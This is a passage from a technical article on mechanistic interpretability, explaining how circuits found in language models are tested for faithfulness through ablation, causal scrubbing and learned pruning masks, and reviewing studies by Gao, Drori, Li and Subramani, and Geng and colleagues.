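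Testing every subset of a circuit can reveal such backups, but the number of subsets doubles with each added part. The best-known circuit for indirect object identification has 26 attention heads and so about 67 million subsets, and the researchers who found it therefore tested only a sample. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) makes exhaustive tests feasible by training a small add-on that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections. The resulting circuit belongs to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

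Causal scrubbing, a stricter test from 2022, treats values with the same label as interchangeable, so swapping them should not change the model's output. Replacing the value of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value from any other text should not change the output either. Suppose the depth channel in the nested-bracket circuit holds 0.25 in a short nested list and 0.1 in a long one, and the model closes two brackets only when the value is above 0.15. If both values are labeled "nested list", they should be interchangeable. But putting 0.1 into the short list makes the model close one bracket instead of two, so the label fails the test.

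A prediction test uses the explanation to predict what the full model will do on new inputs. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted that long nested lists would cause their model to make errors. This test doesn't replace any values inside the model, so it can't produce a misleading result by disturbing them.

| Test | What can run on general text | What needs chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Restoring a single weight only where its label applies | Keeping a whole circuit, since a small one can't predict ordinary text |
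| Necessity | Removing the circuit and listing where predictions change | Measuring the damage to one particular behaviour |
| Causal scrubbing | Swapping values with the same label and measuring the loss | Covering situations that are rare in ordinary text |
| Prediction | Deriving the prediction from labels and weights | Finding or writing inputs on which it could fail |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests single weights without using a task. For a whole circuit, a researcher can first find where in general text removing it has an effect, then write a task to check that finding.

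The value that replaces an ablated node also affects what a test measures. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments vary and concludes that "the ablation determines the task". In indirect object identification, replacing nodes with zero or with averages over general text removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to compute this too. Replacing them with averages over the task's own prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

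### Pruning with learned masks

Gao and colleagues find their circuits by training a mask, a set of on/off switches with one for each node. Each switch depends on a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and the training minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}}(m) + c\sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, and $c$ is the penalty for each node left on. The search for good settings starts with $c$ at 0.0001, where a node is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the loss by more than 0.0001. A switch jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient for training, and the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token.

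After training, the program searches for the fewest nodes that meet the target loss. It then rescales and shifts the pruned model's final scores, because the model's probabilities are often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

Mean ablation always sets a node outside the circuit to its average value over the general training data. This test is easier to pass than the corresponding part of causal scrubbing. Suppose a channel assumed to be irrelevant is 3 on half of all tokens and −3 on the other half. Its average is 0, so mean ablation never disturbs the circuit. Causal scrubbing would insert 3 or −3, and a circuit that did depend on the channel might fail.

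Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural values should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it. They also found that removing the circuits from the full models severely damaged performance on the tasks. But they acknowledge that their circuits "are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Values with the same label are interchangeable in some tasks but not in others. In early experiments, a test that replaced the values of irrelevant nodes with values from other text was also much harder to pass than mean ablation. They think full confidence in a circuit will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing.

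### What pruning found in Drori's models

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a February 2026 post by Drori, gives reason to doubt that unnatural values mostly hurt. Drori trained two-layer models on two billion tokens of short stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, simplified indirect object identification, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The circuits were small and looked interpretable, but they had several faults.

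Pruning could find a circuit that solved a nonsense task. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods,", and "is" after a male name. About 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% on the nonsense answer. The real task took about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit would be weak evidence of a real mechanism in this model.

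One circuit for the real pronoun task lacked an important attention pattern. In the full model, a head in the second layer attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned model has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to all tokens. The pruned model still works because its remaining value nodes are active almost only on names. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

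Nodes also changed their meaning after pruning:

| Node's place in the model | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, names circuit | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Second-layer attention output, names circuit | Shows the gender of the first name | Value at the last token doesn't depend on the first name |
| Second-layer MLP output, question circuit | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Doesn't distinguish questions at the end of a sentence |

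The second and third nodes can't have the same function in the full model as in the circuit. A label based on the pruned model's activations would therefore be wrong about the full model, which is the one the researcher wants to understand.

The most serious fault concerns new inputs. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them. One rule picks the pronoun that matches the first name, and the other picks the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. If both names are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

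Drori ran the pruning 100 times on the model with 3,072 residual channels, changing the random starting values and the order of the data. In 77 runs the loss fell below the 0.15 target. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. The full model is right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't be relying on the second rule, even though circuits using that rule fit the pruning prompts.

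### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Layer normalisation makes some of these small circuits possible. Removing most nodes reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, so the normalisation before the final scores divides by a smaller number and magnifies what remains.

Suppose many nodes in the full model together add 5 in the direction of the right answer, and the stream's size is 10, so the normalised signal is 5/10 = 0.5. A circuit that adds 1 in that direction also reaches 0.5 if pruning shrinks the stream's size to 2. If the program keeps the full model's divisor of 10, the signal is 0.1, and the circuit needs more nodes to reach 0.5.

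Keeping the original divisors made the circuits much larger. The circuits also handled same-gender prompts better in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori thinks keeping the original divisors is right in principle but doesn't fully solve the problem. Gao and colleagues rescale the final scores, which could similarly help a circuit that produces only a weak version of the answer.

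### How far the criticism goes

Most of these experiments used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. A reader who replied to the post had usually found smaller circuits with mean ablation, so the effect on circuit size may depend on the setup. The 100 runs also shared settings that Drori had tuned for that model, so part of the difference between models could come from luck in the tuning.

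The post criticises only the pruning, so the same sparse model might still contain a faithful circuit that this pruning fails to find. It is not yet known whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a stricter test.

Gao and colleagues' three hand-interpreted circuits also have support that Drori's circuits lack. Predictions from the nested-bracket circuit held in the full model, and some nodes in the string-closing circuit kept their meaning on general data. Gao and colleagues also report average circuit sizes over 20 tasks, but they didn't check each of those circuits in this way, so Drori's results cast more doubt on the averages.

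To find a better measure, Drori removed nodes from the full model one at a time and checked whether the circuit contained the 20 most important ones. All the circuits scored poorly. However, the missing nodes were often active on nearly all text and may only keep the model's values in their normal range. Including all of them would make a circuit larger without explaining much more about the task.

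### Searching for the most damaging ablation

Another reply to Drori's post proposes changing which nodes the test removes. In a large network, some nodes cancel each other, and pruning can keep whichever ones give the desired answer. Suppose three nodes add 4, −3 and −1 to the score for "when" after a female name, for a total of 0 in the full model. A circuit with only the first node scores 4, and it passes an ordinary sufficiency test because the test removes both of the others. Restoring only the −3 node reduces the score to 1, which shows that the circuit's result depends on leaving that node out.

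The reply therefore suggests removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or using gradients to search for the subset that does most damage. The circuit $C$ has to perform well even at

$$\max_{m}\; \mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}}(m), \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ for } i \in C,\quad 0 \le m_i \le 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

The search may remove nothing, which leaves the full model. A circuit for the nonsense task would then fail immediately, because the full model doesn't perform that task. The search can also leave enough nodes in place to restore the stream's normal size, so there is no need to fix the normalisation divisors.

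The search needs limits because it could break even a faithful circuit by combining small amounts of noise. The remedy proposed in the reply is to use one choice of ablations for a whole batch of inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar search in VPD, and their decomposition did much worse when the search was longer, so anyone reporting that a circuit passed should also report how extensive the search was. The test would also be less conclusive for the names task, where the full model gives the right answers on the pruning prompts and the circuit's fault appears only on other prompts.

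### Circuits that recur and circuits that belong to one task

A circuit can pass a necessity test without belonging to a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani test two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same nodes matter on most examples of a task. It is specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than on other tasks.

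They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and six tasks, including addition, logic, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, an attribution method selected the most important 10% of nodes. The task's circuit consists of the nodes selected on at least half the prompts. To measure consistency, Li and Subramani calculated how much of each prompt's selection belongs to this shared circuit. For specificity, they removed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts per task:

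$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points and removing the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points.

| Nodes | Attribution method | Share of each prompt's nodes in the task's circuit (median) | Specificity gap |
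|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Whole heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are therefore consistent but not specific, whereas circuits of neurons are the opposite. Removing the circuit shared across tasks usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and component types. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Autoencoder features didn't solve the problem in a preliminary test on one model, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

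One exception is the neuron circuit for indirect object identification, whose removal left accuracy on that task unchanged. The low consistency of neurons also doesn't prove that each prompt uses a different mechanism, since circuits in the Pythia copying experiments had different edges but worked the same way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits with little overlap both match a model's performance on the same task.

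The choice of attribution method also had a large effect on the circuits. With whole components as nodes, the average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A researcher who used only EAP-IG could mistake its tendency to select certain MLP blocks for a mechanism that the tasks share.

### When a better score goes to a worse circuit

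The tests above assume that the more faithful of two circuits gets the better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption on pairs of circuits of the same size, using four tasks in pretrained models with published circuits and ten tasks in small InterpBench models with known mechanisms.

The researchers measured each circuit in two ways. Its faithfulness score compares its output probabilities with the full model's on 100 prompts. Its behavioural score is, on most tasks, the share of its answers that match the full model's on 100 other prompts. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse behavioural score. For the behavioural score, nodes outside the circuit always take values from other prompts (resampling). For the faithfulness score, the researchers compared resampling with setting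 those nodes to averages or zeros.

To separate the scoring from the search for circuits, they made variants of each known circuit by exchanging between one component and 75% of its components for others. With resampling, 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs of variants were misranked on the pretrained models' tasks. They then compared circuits from four automatic discovery methods. Edge-SP, the last in the table, learns a mask over edges, much as Gao and colleagues learn one over nodes. The rates are for the pretrained models:

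| Discovery method | Misranked with resampling | With averages | With zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Most errors with resampling were small. The preferred circuit was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. Each of the 100 prompts had three sets of replacement values, so one point is about three answers on most of these tasks, and sampling noise may explain some of the misrankings. Noise is unlikely to explain the largest errors. In a task about comparing years, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of variant pairs, and the preferred variants were worse by about 26 points on average.

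Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to context distortion, in which the circuit's nodes compute normally but receive inputs they would never receive in the full model. The researchers selected 100 misranked pairs whose wrong order persisted on new prompts, and restored some of the full model's values outside the circuits. This corrected the order in 96 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

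This supports context distortion as a contributing cause. However, the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, and a restored value may give a circuit information it can't compute itself. The behavioural score also depends on ablation, since it uses resampling. A misranking with zeros or averages could therefore mean only that two kinds of ablation disagree, not which is closer to the model's real mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without sharing its mechanism.

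### Which faults remain without a task score

A task-free graph walk avoids the direct cause of Drori's results, because no step optimises a set of nodes to produce a chosen answer. The researcher has no reason to select nodes that happen to cancel usefully, or to exploit the normalisation. The walk also uses no narrow prompts from which to learn the wrong pronoun rule. Labels come from the full model on general text, so they describe what a node does before any pruning. Drori expects single-prompt attribution graphs to be more faithful for a similar reason, but says that someone should check.

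These advantages are still only expectations, because no one has yet assembled a complete language-model circuit this way. The walk also selects in its own way, since keeping only the edges that fit can leave out connections that cancel the circuit's effect. As with pruning, the remedy is to put back some of the omitted nodes and check whether the circuit still works.

Other faults don't depend on a task score. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one in a small logical model whose mechanism is known. Suppose feature A activates feature B, which activates feature C. A cross-layer transcoder can write A's effect directly into the later layer, so the graph shows A leading straight to C. The prediction is right, but the graph leaves out B. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this because the shorter route needs fewer active features. Preliminary evidence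 suggests that similar discrepancies occur in real language models. This particular error can't occur in a weight-sparse network, because the edges are the model's own weights.

Choosing nodes is also a problem for task-free methods. Whole attention heads may appear in circuits for so many behaviours that they reveal little about any one of them, while individual neurons may account for only some examples of a behaviour. Backup routes can make a correct circuit look unnecessary. Any test that removes large parts of the model can distort the inputs to the remaining parts, regardless of how the circuit was found.

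It makes sense to start with small changes to the full model, such as removing one edge or swapping two values with the same label, because these leave nearly all of the context intact. The next step is to remove the whole circuit, run the model on general text, and check whether predictions change where the labels imply they should. For the string-closing circuit, most of the change should be at closing quotation marks. Removing a random set of similar nodes gives a baseline for how much predictions change. If the circuit passes, the researcher can write down a prediction for unusual inputs before running the full model on them. In Drori's names task, two prompts with names of the same gender would have been a good first test.
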